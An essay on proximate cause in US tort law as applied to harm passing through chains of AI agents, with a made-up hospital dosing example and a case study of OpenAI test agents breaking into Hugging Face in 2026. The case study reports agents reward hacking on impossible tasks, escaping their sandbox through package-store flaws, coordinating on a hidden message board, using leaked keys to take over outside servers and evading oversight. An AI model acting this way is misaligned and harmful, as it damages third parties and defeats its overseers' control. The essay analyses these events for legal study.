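# Proximate cause and harm that passes through chains of AI agents

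## How tort law connects an act to a harm

Tort law lets an injured person claim money from whoever wrongfully caused the injury. In the United States, most tort law is state law, and judges developed most of it case by case. Every claim needs a causal link between the wrong and the harm. Part of that link is proximate cause, which excludes harms too remote from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. Courts developed the doctrine in cases about railways, fires and firearms, where an act usually led to an injury through a few people and some physical force.

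The route from an act to a harm can be much longer when it runs through AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and can act through tools, such as a browser, a code runner or a payment service. Firms join agents into pipelines in which agents, tools and people pass work to one another, often under different owners. When someone is hurt at the end of a pipeline, a court has to decide whose conduct caused the injury and whose was too remote for liability.

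A court will find little precedent on harm that passes through chains of AI agents. In 2024 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors whose summaries of the common law carry great weight in court, announced a project on AI and physical harm called *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. On the project's page, the law professor Mark Geistfeld, one of its two drafters, explains that there were too few decided cases to summarise, and he lists the division of responsibility along a many-layered supply chain among the hard questions. The other drafter, Ramakrishnan, reports in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that courts have since started work on a first large batch of suits over AI models. For now they are deciding these suits under the ordinary law of accidents.

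### Negligence and product liability

Most accident claims are negligence claims. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed a duty (usually to take reasonable care), that the defendant breached it, and that the plaintiff suffered damage of a kind the law recognises. To prove causation, the plaintiff must also show that the breach was both a factual cause of the damage, meaning roughly that the damage would not have happened without it, and a proximate cause. A pedestrian injured by a driver who was looking at a phone would have little trouble proving all five elements.

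In Ramakrishnan's reading of the law, negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies today to developers, the firms that build AI models. The deployer is the firm that puts a model or agent into service, and the user is the person or firm that gives it a task. One company can fill more than one of these roles.

In product liability, a plaintiff who sues the commercial seller of a defective product does not have to show that the seller was careless, only that the product was defective when sold and that the defect caused the injury. This is a form of strict liability, which means liability without proof of carelessness. The difference from negligence is smaller in practice. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, list three kinds of defect (in design, in manufacture and in warnings) and note that the inquiry into a design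 often looks much like an inquiry into carelessness. The defect must also be both a factual and a proximate cause of the harm, so a plaintiff who does not have to prove fault must still prove causation through the chain.

Courts have not settled whether an AI model counts as a product. Ramakrishnan finds no state court that has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service, though some recent decisions have treated apps and one chatbot as products. Even if models were products, product liability would cover only harm that comes through sale or distribution. It would not apply if a thief stole a model from a developer's servers and used it to hurt people, but the developer could still be liable in negligence for its poor security.

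An AI agent has no money and no legal personality, so the defendant is always a person or firm behind it. Sometimes the claim rests on the defendant's own carelessness. Gabison and Xian point to negligent selection, where a firm picks an unsuitable agent without due diligence, and to negligent supervision, which they think fits better once an agent starts choosing other agents for subtasks. The alternative is vicarious liability, where one party is liable for another's wrong because of their relationship, as an employer is for an employee's. Applying it to software requires accepting that a program can commit a wrong.

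### Factual cause and the two fires

The ordinary test for factual cause is the but-for test. Section 26 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* states that conduct is a factual cause of harm when the harm would not have occurred without it. A Restatement is the Institute's summary of an area of law, and it isn't binding until a court adopts it, which courts often do. The comments to the section add that a defendant's conduct need only be one of the causes. This matters in a long chain, because the defendant's conduct remains a factual cause whether the other causes are innocent or wrongful, known or unknown.

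A court applying the but-for test asks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's breach specifically. Suppose a developer carelessly skips a round of safety tests and releases a model, which then gives someone advice that injures them. The injury would not have happened without the model, but releasing a model is not in itself a wrong. As Ramakrishnan explains, the plaintiff has to show that the missing tests would have changed the outcome, perhaps because the developer would have seen the problem and held the model back or added safeguards. Scholars call this requirement tortious-aspect causation, and it can defeat a claim even against a firm that was plainly both careless and involved.

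The but-for test fails when each of two causes was enough to produce the harm. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway*, a 1920 Minnesota case, a fire from a railway engine merged with another fire and burned the plaintiff's property. If either fire alone would have burned the property, the railway can argue that it would have burned anyway. If someone carelessly set the second fire, that person can argue the same, and the owner collects from nobody. Open Casebook's *Causation*, a teaching text, objects that a surplus of negligence should not result in no liability.

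Section 27 of the Restatement fixes this problem. If several acts occur and each alone would have been a factual cause of the harm at the same time, "each act is regarded as a factual cause of the harm" (quoted in Petrie-Flom Center, 2022). Courts had long disagreed about whether the rule should apply when the second fire had an innocent cause, such as lightning, because the owner would then have lost everything even if no one had done wrong. Sebok (2024) reads section 27 as firmly adopting the *Anderson* position, under which the railway is liable whether or not the second fire was innocent.

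The exception is narrow, because two causes that had to combine to do the damage are both but-for causes already and need no special rule. Older Restatements offered a looser test, whether the conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, and many courts came to use it whenever a harm had several causes. The 2010 Restatement dropped that test. Garmisa (2021) reports that the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts found the reasons for dropping it persuasive and now applies the but-for test in most cases, including those with several alleged causes. The but-for test suits pipelines of AI agents fairly well, because their links mostly run in series and each link in a series is usually necessary to the result.

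### Proximate cause and the risk standard

On its own, the but-for test identifies far too many causes. The engineer who taught the programmer who wrote the faulty code is a but-for cause of what the code did. A second rule has to narrow the list, and the most famous attempt at one is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad*, which New York's highest court decided in 1928.

A man carrying a package ran for a moving train. One railway guard reached out to pull him in, another pushed him from behind, and the package fell onto the rails. It held fireworks, though nothing about it showed this. They exploded, and the shock knocked over some scales at the far end of the platform, which struck Helen Palsgraf. Judge Benjamin Cardozo, for a narrow majority, held that even if the guards were careless towards the man and his parcel, they were not careless towards Palsgraf. He reasoned that nobody could have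 foreseen danger to a person standing where she stood, so the guards had not broken any duty the railway owed her. Judge William Andrews dissented. He argued that a careless person wrongs everyone whom the carelessness in fact injures, and that the law then draws a line at some point for reasons of convenience and rough justice. He called that line proximate cause, and he would have allowed Palsgraf to recover damages.

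Courts have largely accepted Cardozo's idea that liability should follow the risk that made the act careless, although they now mostly apply it under Andrews's heading of proximate cause. Under section 29 of the Restatement, a defendant is liable only for physical harm that results from "the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious". The Institute calls the topic "scope of liability", a name many courts have not yet adopted. Writing for the Supreme Court of Iowa in *Thompson v. Kaczinski*, Hecht (2009) adopted the section and explained that the name was changed because jurors who hear "proximate cause" tend to think a harm has only one cause, the one nearest in time or place.

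In the Restatement's illustration of this standard, a hunter comes home and hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it and breaks a toe. The hunter was careless, and the injury would not have happened otherwise, but the hunter is not liable for it. Handing over the gun was careless because the child might shoot someone, and that danger did not include dropping an object that a child of that size can easily hold.

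*Thompson* itself was harder. A couple in rural Iowa took a trampoline apart and left the pieces loose in their yard, about thirty-eight feet from a gravel road. A few weeks later a thunderstorm blew the top onto the road. Charles Thompson, a pastor driving between two churches, swerved to miss it and rolled his car. The trial judge threw the case out because the couple could not have foreseen the accident. Hecht sent it back for trial, using a two-step method from the Restatement's comments. The court first lists all the harms that a jury could find made the conduct careless, and then asks whether a reasonable jury could find the plaintiff's harm on the list. High winds do come to Iowa in September, and an injured motorist could well be on it. (One justice agreed with the result but complained that nothing in the record showed how the wind had got hold of the trampoline.)

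Many courts still ask about foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable person in the defendant's place would have anticipated harm of this kind. In negligence cases the two tests usually give the same answer. Neither test settles how broadly to describe the harm, a dispute of some importance for AI developers.

### Intervening acts

In a pipeline of AI agents, harm nearly always comes through a later act by a person or another agent. An intervening act is one that comes between the defendant's conduct and the harm and helps cause the harm. If it relieves the defendant of liability, lawyers call it a superseding cause. According to the notes to California's jury instruction in Justia's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense*, a superseding cause relieves the defendant of liability even when the defendant's negligence was a substantial factor in the harm.

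Older doctrine granted this relief readily. *Proximate Cause Explained*, in the University of Chicago Law Review, describes how the Harvard professor Joseph Beale treated explosives carelessly left lying about. Beale thought the owner's responsibility ended once an adult took them, so if a child later got them from the adult, the owner was not the proximate cause of whatever the child did. Under a rule like that, the first human approval in a pipeline would end most liability for those further up.

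Section 34 of the Restatement instead keeps the earlier actor liable for harms within the risks that made the earlier conduct wrongful, even when an independent act or a force of nature is also a factual cause of the harm. This is in substance the same rule as section 29. A later act does not relieve the defendant of liability if it is the very thing the defendant should have guarded against.

A Colorado case shows that liability can depend on how a court describes the chain of events. In 2014 a drunken passenger in Denver began to beat his taxi driver. When a passer-by, Jose Garcia, stepped in, the passenger attacked him, took the cab, and ran him over with it. Garcia sued the cab company for failing to fit a partition and cameras, and a jury awarded $1,605,000, assigning 45 percent of the fault to the company and 55 percent to the attacker. The court of appeals divided the seven-minute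 episode into three crimes (the beating, the theft of the cab, and its use as a weapon) and ruled that the last two were superseding causes. In *Garcia v. Colorado Cab Company* (Hood, 2023), a unanimous Colorado Supreme Court restored the jury's verdict. An intervening act, even a crime, does not relieve the defendant of liability if it was reasonably foreseeable. A superseding act must be fully independent of the original negligence. The court's example of harm outside the limit is lightning striking a rescuer at a house fire. Except in the clearest cases, the jury decides whether an act is superseding.

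Defendants in AI cases will be tempted to slice events this way, because a pipeline can take hundreds of recorded steps in a minute and a lawyer can argue that any one of them was the new and independent act that broke the chain. New Mexico has limited this argument. Discussing *Torres v. El Paso Electric Company* in *Tort Law*, Loehr (2002) reports that the state no longer applies the doctrine of independent intervening cause where the competing causes are several parties' negligence, and the jury compares their fault instead.

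### Dividing the bill, and losses nobody pays for

When more than one party is liable, most states divide responsibility by comparative fault. The jury assigns each party a percentage of the fault, and the victim's own percentage reduces what the victim can collect. In many states, a large enough percentage bars the victim's claim entirely. How much each liable party must then pay depends on the state.

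Under joint and several liability, the victim may collect the whole award from any one responsible party. A party that pays more than its share can then sue the others for the excess, a claim called contribution. If one of the wrongdoers is bankrupt, abroad or impossible to find, the other defendants bear that loss. Under several liability, each party pays only its own share, so there is usually no excess to recover, and the victim bears the loss of any share that can't be collected. A defendant with a 45 percent share can therefore owe the whole award under joint and several liability, but only 45 percent of it under several liability. Many states mix the two rules.

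Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, argues for joint and several liability whenever more than one person or firm controlled an AI agent. The victim would then not have to pursue every owner in the pipeline. The usual objection to the rule is that a rich firm with a small part in the accident may have to pay for a poor one with a large part.

Under the economic loss rule, negligence law generally gives no remedy for purely financial harm, meaning money lost without injury to the plaintiff's body or property. Wages lost after a broken leg can be recovered because they follow from a physical injury. Ramakrishnan traces the rule through two classic cases. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint*, a dry dock carelessly damaged a steamboat's propeller, and a third party with a contract to use the boat could not recover from the dock. In *Ultramares v. Touche*, accountants prepared a careless audit,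 a lender relied on it and lost money, and Cardozo rejected the lender's claim. The rule has exceptions where the parties had a contract or some other special relationship.

Ramakrishnan imagines an AI agent that defrauds a stranger to keep its user's online business profitable. The developer was careless in releasing the agent, and the fraud was foreseeable. Under the orthodox rule, the stranger still has no negligence claim against the developer, just as someone who lost money on the market after hearing a stock trader's escaped parrot talk about shares would have none. Because much of what agents do is buying, paying and trading, this rule could exclude a large class of victims before a court considers causation. Courts do not yet recognise a general duty to take care against releasing agents whose acts would be intentional torts or crimes if a person did them, and Ramakrishnan argues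 that they should.

### Inside a pipeline

A traveller asks an assistant to book a week in Lisbon for under $2,000. An agent called the orchestrator receives this goal, breaks it into tasks, and assigns the flights to one sub-agent and the hotel to another. Each sub-agent uses tools, perhaps a search engine, an airline's booking interface and a payment service. Software called a connector often sits between agent and tool and translates data from one system's format into another's. The sub-agents return their results to the orchestrator, which may show the traveller a summary and wait for a click before any money moves. Gabison and Xian describe much the same structure, with further agents on the platform that check for safety, security and legal compliance.

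The traveller sees one product, but several parties may be behind it. One firm may sell the assistant, and a second may run the platform that hosts it. The hotel sub-agent may belong to a third, which rents the underlying model from a fourth. The airline owns its booking interface, and a small company or volunteer may have written the connector. Even a single agent can involve several parties. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief, lists separate ones for collecting the data, training the model, adapting it, designing the interface, and writing the scaffolding, the software layer that connects the model to its tools. The brief calls this the "many hands" problem and expects it to get worse as agents delegate to other agents, or to people, whom nobody named at the start.

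The owners may also have kept an interaction log, a time-stamped record of instructions, messages, tool calls and approvals. Each owner may hold only its own part of the log.

### A hospital, three firms and a misread unit

An invented case shows how the but-for test applies to such a chain. A hospital uses firm A's agent to handle prescriptions. A doctor orders a drug for a nine-year-old, and A's agent delegates the dosing to firm B's agent. B's agent gets the child's weight from the hospital's records through firm C's connector. The record lists 66 pounds, but the connector misreads the unit and passes on 66 kilograms. At ten milligrams per kilogram, B's agent calculates a dose of 660 milligrams. The child weighs about 30 kilograms, so the correct dose is 300 milligrams. A hospital pharmacist approves the order, a nurse gives the drug, and the child suffers a lasting injury that the correct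 dose would not have caused.

Firm C is the easiest case. If the connector had read the unit correctly, the dose would have been 300 milligrams and the child would have gone home. For a negligence claim, the family must still identify something C did carelessly, and they might argue that C never tried the connector on records kept in pounds. One such trial would have exposed the fault, and C would presumably have fixed it, so the breach passes the test. If the connector counts as a product, the defect passes too, and the family doesn't need to show what a trial would have revealed.

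Firm B's agent calculated the dose correctly. The family cannot rely on the fact that there would have been no dose without B, because calculating doses is not a wrong. Suppose they argue instead that B should have built in a check of weight against age. Sixty-six kilograms is an adult's weight, so if B's agent received the child's age, the check would have stopped the order, and its absence is a factual cause of the injury. If the connector sent only the weight, the check would have had no age to compare it with. B may have been just as careless in leaving out the check, but its absence was not a factual cause of the injury.

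For firm A, the answer depends on which failing the family pleads. If A chose B's agent without checking its record of errors, that may be negligent selection. But any rival dosing agent would have taken the same wrong number from the same connector, so a better choice would have changed nothing, and the claim fails. If A's agent had the whole prescription, including the patient's age, and A set no upper limit on doses for children, the family has a second claim. That claim survives because a limit of 400 milligrams would have caught this dose.

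The pharmacist's approval was necessary, because the drug could not leave the pharmacy without it. Whether the pharmacist's *carelessness* was necessary depends on what the screen showed. If it showed the dose beside the child's age and weight, a careful pharmacist would have stopped, so the hasty click is a factual cause, and the hospital is responsible for it as the pharmacist's employer. If it showed only the drug's name and a green tick, a careful pharmacist would have clicked as well. The family would then have a better claim against the firm that designed the screen, or against the hospital for agreeing to work with it.

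So C, B, A and the hospital can all be factual causes, and none of them escapes liability merely by proving that another was more at fault. Later doctrines determine how blame is divided among them and whether the approval relieves the firms upstream of it of liability.

One change to the facts raises the problem of the two fires again. Suppose that the dose was right but the child was allergic to the drug. C's connector carelessly dropped the allergy warning from the record, but the pharmacist never opened the warnings page and would have missed it anyway. Neither failure is a but-for cause of the harm, because correcting only one of them would not have brought the warning to the pharmacist's attention. Under the wording of Section 27, both seem to count as factual causes, since each would have been one if the other party had behaved properly. It is less certain that every court would extend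 a rule about fires to two omissions. When a car had bad brakes but its driver never tried to use them, courts have sometimes held that the supplier of the brakes was not liable.

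## OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other AI developers, although nobody had told them to. The harm passed through hundreds of agents, another firm's software, login keys that strangers had leaked, and weak points in Hugging Face's own systems. Two lawsuits now ask a California court to hold OpenAI responsible. Unlike the hospital example, where each link had a different owner, this case involves agents that all belonged to OpenAI, and the hard part is working out which of OpenAI's choices caused the harm.

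### The test and the warnings

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find a weakness in software and build a working attack on it. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone on an isolated virtual computer. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI explains that it had switched off the filters that stop its public products from doing dangerous cyber work, to measure the most the models could do. An internal research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork and never intended to release, did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running with fewer safeguards than customers get, played a smaller part.

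Some of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. Instead of giving up, the agents usually went looking for the answers. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning the reward in a way the designers did not intend. Most of the agents already had the text that counted as a solution, but some had read online that the grader also checked how an agent had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so breaking into Hugging Face could not have improved any agent's score.

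The trouble began two months earlier, during training. OpenAI let agents install software from Artifactory, a package store made by JFrog that OpenAI ran on its own machines. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the store asking other agents for it. Others found the note and added their own, and agents began using the store as a message board. Agents also exploited flaws in the store to get past their isolation and reach the internet, first in late May and again on 8 July.

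Staff saw parts of this as it happened. In late May an internal team noticed unauthorized internet access and an agent using the message board. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the store as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. By the night of 4 July the agents' traffic had knocked the store offline, and the people repairing it found that an intruder had taken administrator control. They took the store down, withdrew a shared password, blocked the flaw they had found and reported it to JFrog. But the leaders of that response did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. The cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

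### The intrusion and its discovery

Within a day or so the agents were online again and had built a new message board. On 10 July one of them found 14 working Hugging Face login keys in a public dataset and posted them for the others. On 11 July agents used leaked keys and flaws in how Hugging Face processed uploaded datasets to run their own commands on its servers. In less than 13 hours they went from a single server process to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. By 13 July they had run code on 41 of the company's dataset servers and copied four private code repositories and some private data.

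Some agents noticed the problem, according to their recorded reasoning. One noted that its instructions did not cover real outside systems and paused, then continued when another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Others read the board, described the activity as unethical and did not take part.

Hugging Face discovered the break-in before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how its AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion. The company closed the flaws and rebuilt the affected machines without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alarm went off at OpenAI because the agents were by then attacking its internal systems. The next day, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face keys among the agents' files, and the two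 companies realised they were dealing with the same incident.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face informed it. OpenAI says its own alert came first and Hugging Face confirmed the connection. The difference matters little to causation because, as KQED reported, Hugging Face had shut down the attack days earlier.

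Published counts of the agents and their actions differ because they count different things. Early accounts spoke of one or two agents, according to *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026). The larger numbers come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), in which three outside researchers published their findings from six days at OpenAI. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the message board between 7 and 13 July, 700 of which joined the attack. OpenAI has called the 700 figure accurate, and it is consistent with the "hundreds" in the state's complaint. An agent here is one run of a model in its own sandbox, so the 700 were copies of the same two models.

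Hugging Face first put the number of actions at more than 17,000 recorded events, and later at about 17,600. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks the later figure down by day. Of those actions, 4,914 fall on 9 and 10 July, before the agents had entered Hugging Face, which leaves about 12,700 for the three days of the intrusion. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* explains the differing durations in the same way. The whole campaign lasted about four and a half days, and the agents spent about two and a half of them inside Hugging Face. The larger figure of 70,000 is the number of messages and files that agents exchanged on the board.

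### Which failures were factual causes

OpenAI's decision to run the tests was a but-for cause of the break-in. But running a hacking test is not wrongful in itself, just as calculating a dose was not in the hospital example, so a plaintiff suing for negligence has to identify a specific failing.

The restart on 7 July is the best candidate. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in cyber tests, and the attack would not have happened if OpenAI had kept those tests off until it understood what had happened in the package store. A week's delay would not have been enough, because tests that resumed unchanged would probably have led to the same result later. The plaintiff would need to show that a careful company would have kept looking until it found the message board. That shouldn't be very hard, given that another team had seen the board in May and responders had traced an alert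 to it in June. OpenAI would answer that it had repaired the flaw it knew about, and that the agents then used a previously unknown one.

OpenAI has come close to conceding that monitoring would have prevented the breach. It had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, and it used this on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI improved that system with hindsight, and the but-for test calls for a comparison with the monitoring a careful firm would have had in July. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and in June, staff who received one let the run continue. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive a severe alert must pause the activity if they can't rule out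 a false alarm within 30 minutes.

A test that OpenAI built after the incident doesn't settle whether the missing safeguards would have prevented the attack. In that test, the software and standing instructions from OpenAI's public products cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. But that figure describes a single run, and there were a great many runs. Suppose (with invented numbers) that each of 1,200 agents had a 10 percent chance of attacking an outside system, and that the safeguards would have reduced it to 0.1 percent. If the agents acted independently, the chance that at least one would attack is still about 70 percent. A plaintiff who must prove that the safeguards would more likely than not have prevented any attack would lose on those numbers. The real agents did not act independently, and a lone attacker might not have got far without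 the others' discoveries, so the safeguards' true effect could be much larger. OpenAI would also argue that leaving the safeguards off was no breach, because a test with them on could not have measured what OpenAI wanted to measure. If so, that is a reason to expect stronger containment and closer monitoring of the test.

The impossible tasks probably pass the but-for test too. Since 93 percent of the tasks under discussion came from the unsolved set, a test without that set would have left far fewer agents stuck and looking for a workaround. It is harder to argue that including the impossible tasks was careless, because a test of maximum ability needs tasks that no model has yet solved, and nobody can be sure in advance which of those are impossible. But ExploitGym's makers had warned that some might be impossible, and OpenAI now says it is training agents to stop safely when a task is broken.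 A plaintiff might do better to plead that the agents had no such way to stop than that the tasks were too difficult.

Flaws in JFrog's package store let the agents out of their sandbox. A flaw that nobody knew about does not prove that JFrog was careless. If JFrog was at fault, whether its conduct was a factual cause depends on which failing the plaintiff pleads. OpenAI blocked one flaw on 5 and 6 July, and by 8 July the agents were using another, so correcting any single mistake in the code might have changed nothing. A general security review that caught all the flaws would have kept the agents in. If the package store counts as a product, a plaintiff could plead the flaws together as one defect. JFrog could reply that it sold a store for software packages and that OpenAI chose to use it to help contain the agents.

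The break-in also could not have happened without Hugging Face's own weaknesses. Hugging Face disclosed two faults in how it processed datasets, which it has since fixed. The agents had spread through its systems over a weekend, and it has changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Users who left their login keys in public were also a cause. OpenAI remains part of the causal chain, though a finding that Hugging Face was careless would reduce the damages Hugging Face could recover.

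The agents' cooperation was probably necessary too. One agent found the keys, others worked out how to use them, and they shared each discovery with the rest through the board. A court would not need to decide which of the 700 agents mattered, because OpenAI ran them all. If they had belonged to 20 companies, each company could have argued that the attack would have succeeded without its agents, and the court would have faced the same problem as with the two fires. OpenAI might have prevented the cooperation, but in court the cooperation may mainly help OpenAI, which could cite it as a reason why nobody could have foreseen the attack.

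### Two lawsuits, neither of them by the victim

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September. Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that LASST sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows suits over business practices that break another law. Here that law is the state's computer crime statute, which prohibits knowingly accessing a computer system without permission or causing someone else to do so. LASST alleges that OpenAI's people caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". It also relies on section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, which since January has barred the defence that an AI caused the harm autonomously.

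The layers exist because LASST did not own the computers. The computer crime statute lets the system's owner sue for damages, but Hugging Face has not done so. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said in July that he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. LASST therefore has to show an injury of its own. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), it pleads that its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the incident. It seeks only an injunction and its legal fees, not damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

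California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, filed *People v. OpenAI* in the same court on 16 November. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), citing the BBC, notes that it appears to be the first suit by a US state over the incident. Bonta also uses the Unfair Competition Law, mainly to argue that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tests its models. He adds a claim of public nuisance, which covers conduct that interferes with the safety or comfort of a whole community. He seeks civil penalties and court orders to change how the company works. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that he also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices he challenges. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out one company over a problem that every major AI lab has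 identified. He pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened.

Neither suit appears to have produced a ruling by early December 2026. Also in November, four other nonprofits sued OpenAI and four of its competitors in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). LASST's founder is among their lawyers.

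### What the suits can settle about proximate cause

The break-in may matter less to the law of proximate cause than the headlines suggested. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence, a court would ask whether the break-in was among the risks that made OpenAI's testing careless. Neither of these suits directly raises that question.

LASST's case faces a causal question before it reaches the hack. The Unfair Competition Law requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property *as a result of* the unlawful practice, and LASST's loss arose because its own staff decided to spend time on the incident. OpenAI can argue that this free choice, rather than the break-in, caused the loss. A 2023 California Supreme Court decision weakens that argument. The court let a medical association sue the insurer Aetna based on diverted staff time, provided the association had not spent that time on the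 lawsuit itself.

If the case gets further, the court will have to interpret the words "causes to be accessed". If a company gives an agent a task and the agent breaks into a stranger's computer to complete it, the company is a but-for cause of the access. The statute also requires knowledge, and a company that carelessly failed to foresee a break-in was negligent but did not act knowingly. So LASST has to argue, as Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* puts it, that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control before the attack. Even that may not be enough, because OpenAI could have known that its agents had escaped without knowing that they were entering Hugging Face. LASST could try to close that gap by arguing wilful blindness. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, raise the similar question of whether the federal hacking statute covers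 a company when the intruder is an autonomous agent.

The nuisance claim has more to do with proximate cause. In the trampoline case, the Iowa court began by listing the harms that made the conduct careless, and the state's claim mostly concerns the equivalent list for OpenAI's tests. Bonta wants an order to end a continuing danger, so he has to show what the tests put at risk. He pleads that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. A finding that the tests endanger outside computer systems in general would be most of what Hugging Face needed for its own case, though it would bind other courts as precedent only if an appeal court published an opinion. The claim that OpenAI misled the public can succeed without any finding on proximate cause, because it depends on what the company told people about its tests.

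The suits may do more to establish what happened than to clarify the law. Bonta complains that OpenAI gave him little beyond public material in response to his subpoenas. If either case reaches discovery, OpenAI may have to produce its internal records of the decision not to stop the run in June and of the restart on 7 July. Any later negligence suit would depend on those two decisions.

### Was the attack "entirely foreseeable"?

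The California Attorney General alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. Some of the warnings behind this claim are much stronger than others.

OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and the state quotes those warnings against it. Warnings that broad would make almost any AI cyberattack foreseeable, and they would not have given OpenAI specific guidance on what to do on 7 July. The state's allegation that OpenAI knew its models could be deceptive and destructive in pursuit of a task is more specific. It concerns the same sort of model, and it explains why the company isolated the agents.

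The events of the preceding weeks are much better evidence. By the time of the restart, people at OpenAI had seen agents reach the internet without permission, leave each other messages and, during this same test, seize control of an internal system. Negligence law generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in their jobs, so it may not help OpenAI much that the relevant employees never shared what they knew with each other. Worse, OpenAI's later timeline shows that on 26 May, agents on unrelated work had already used leaked Hugging Face keys to write to that company's site. But investigators pieced this together afterwards, and it is not yet public whether anyone at OpenAI knew of it in May or June.

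In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI writes that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The shorter summary published the same day uses "should" instead of "could", which is more useful to a plaintiff. But both sentences refer to hindsight, and a court judges foreseeability by what a reasonable firm would have anticipated at the time.

Some evidence also favors OpenAI. Its technical report attributes the episode to a rare and unexpected combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew other agents in. One of the outside investigators, a professional AI risk researcher, called the incident "absolutely wild" in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence and discussed what had surprised her. Her surprise carries some weight, but she had not been receiving OpenAI's alerts in June. Hugging Face also wrote, before it knew who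 was responsible, that the attack matched a scenario the industry had been forecasting.

Whether the harm was foreseeable depends largely on how a court describes it. It was hard to predict that 700 agents would coordinate a raid to steal test answers they did not need, but at least after 5 July, it was not hard to predict that agents in a hacking test would get out and hack someone. The state has a good case about the restart and a weaker one about the testing programme as a whole, and the warnings do not fully justify the word "entirely".

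### Whether Hugging Face could recover its losses

If Hugging Face sued for negligence, it would face the economic loss rule, because nobody was hurt and most of its losses were money spent. Its disclosure mentions rebuilt machines, replaced credentials, outside forensic specialists and staff who worked around the clock. In 2019, the California Supreme Court applied the rule against local businesses that had lost trade after a huge gas leak near Los Angeles.

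Hugging Face could avoid the rule by showing damage to its property. The agents ran their own programs on its machines, created new processes and altered a private code repository, and the company had to rebuild the servers they had compromised. If a court accepted that as property damage, Hugging Face could also recover the related costs, just as someone with a broken leg can recover lost wages. But courts have disagreed about whether interference with software and data counts as property damage, and here the hardware still worked. The copying of data is weaker evidence of damage, because it leaves the original in place. Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models or datasets.

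Hugging Face could also plead a special relationship, the main exception to the rule, but the exception seems to fit this case poorly. To decide whether such a relationship exists, California courts ask, among other things, whether the defendant meant its dealings to affect the plaintiff. OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer, but its tests were unrelated to that account, and it did not mean them to affect Hugging Face.

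So the rule could well defeat most of a negligence claim, even if the attack was foreseeable and the chain of causes was clear. The company has a better option in the computer crime statute, which covers an owner's losses from unlawful access, including the cost of checking what an intruder has changed, and does not require injury or physical damage. But Hugging Face would have to prove knowledge, which is also an obstacle for LASST.

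Hugging Face's users would find it even harder to recover their losses. The company advised them to replace their access keys as a precaution. A firm that spent a week doing so has lost only time and money, and the damage that led to the loss was to someone else's systems. Its position is close to that of the business that had hired the steamboat in *Robins Dry Dock*, and it would probably recover nothing in negligence.

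## Whether a developer must foresee the path or only the kind of harm

California says the attack on Hugging Face was entirely foreseeable, and OpenAI says it came from a rare combination of circumstances. Both can be right, because California describes the attack in general terms and OpenAI describes it step by step. Lawyers call this the level-of-generality problem. Almost any accident looks predictable when it is described simply as an injury, but looks like a freak event when every step that led to it is listed.

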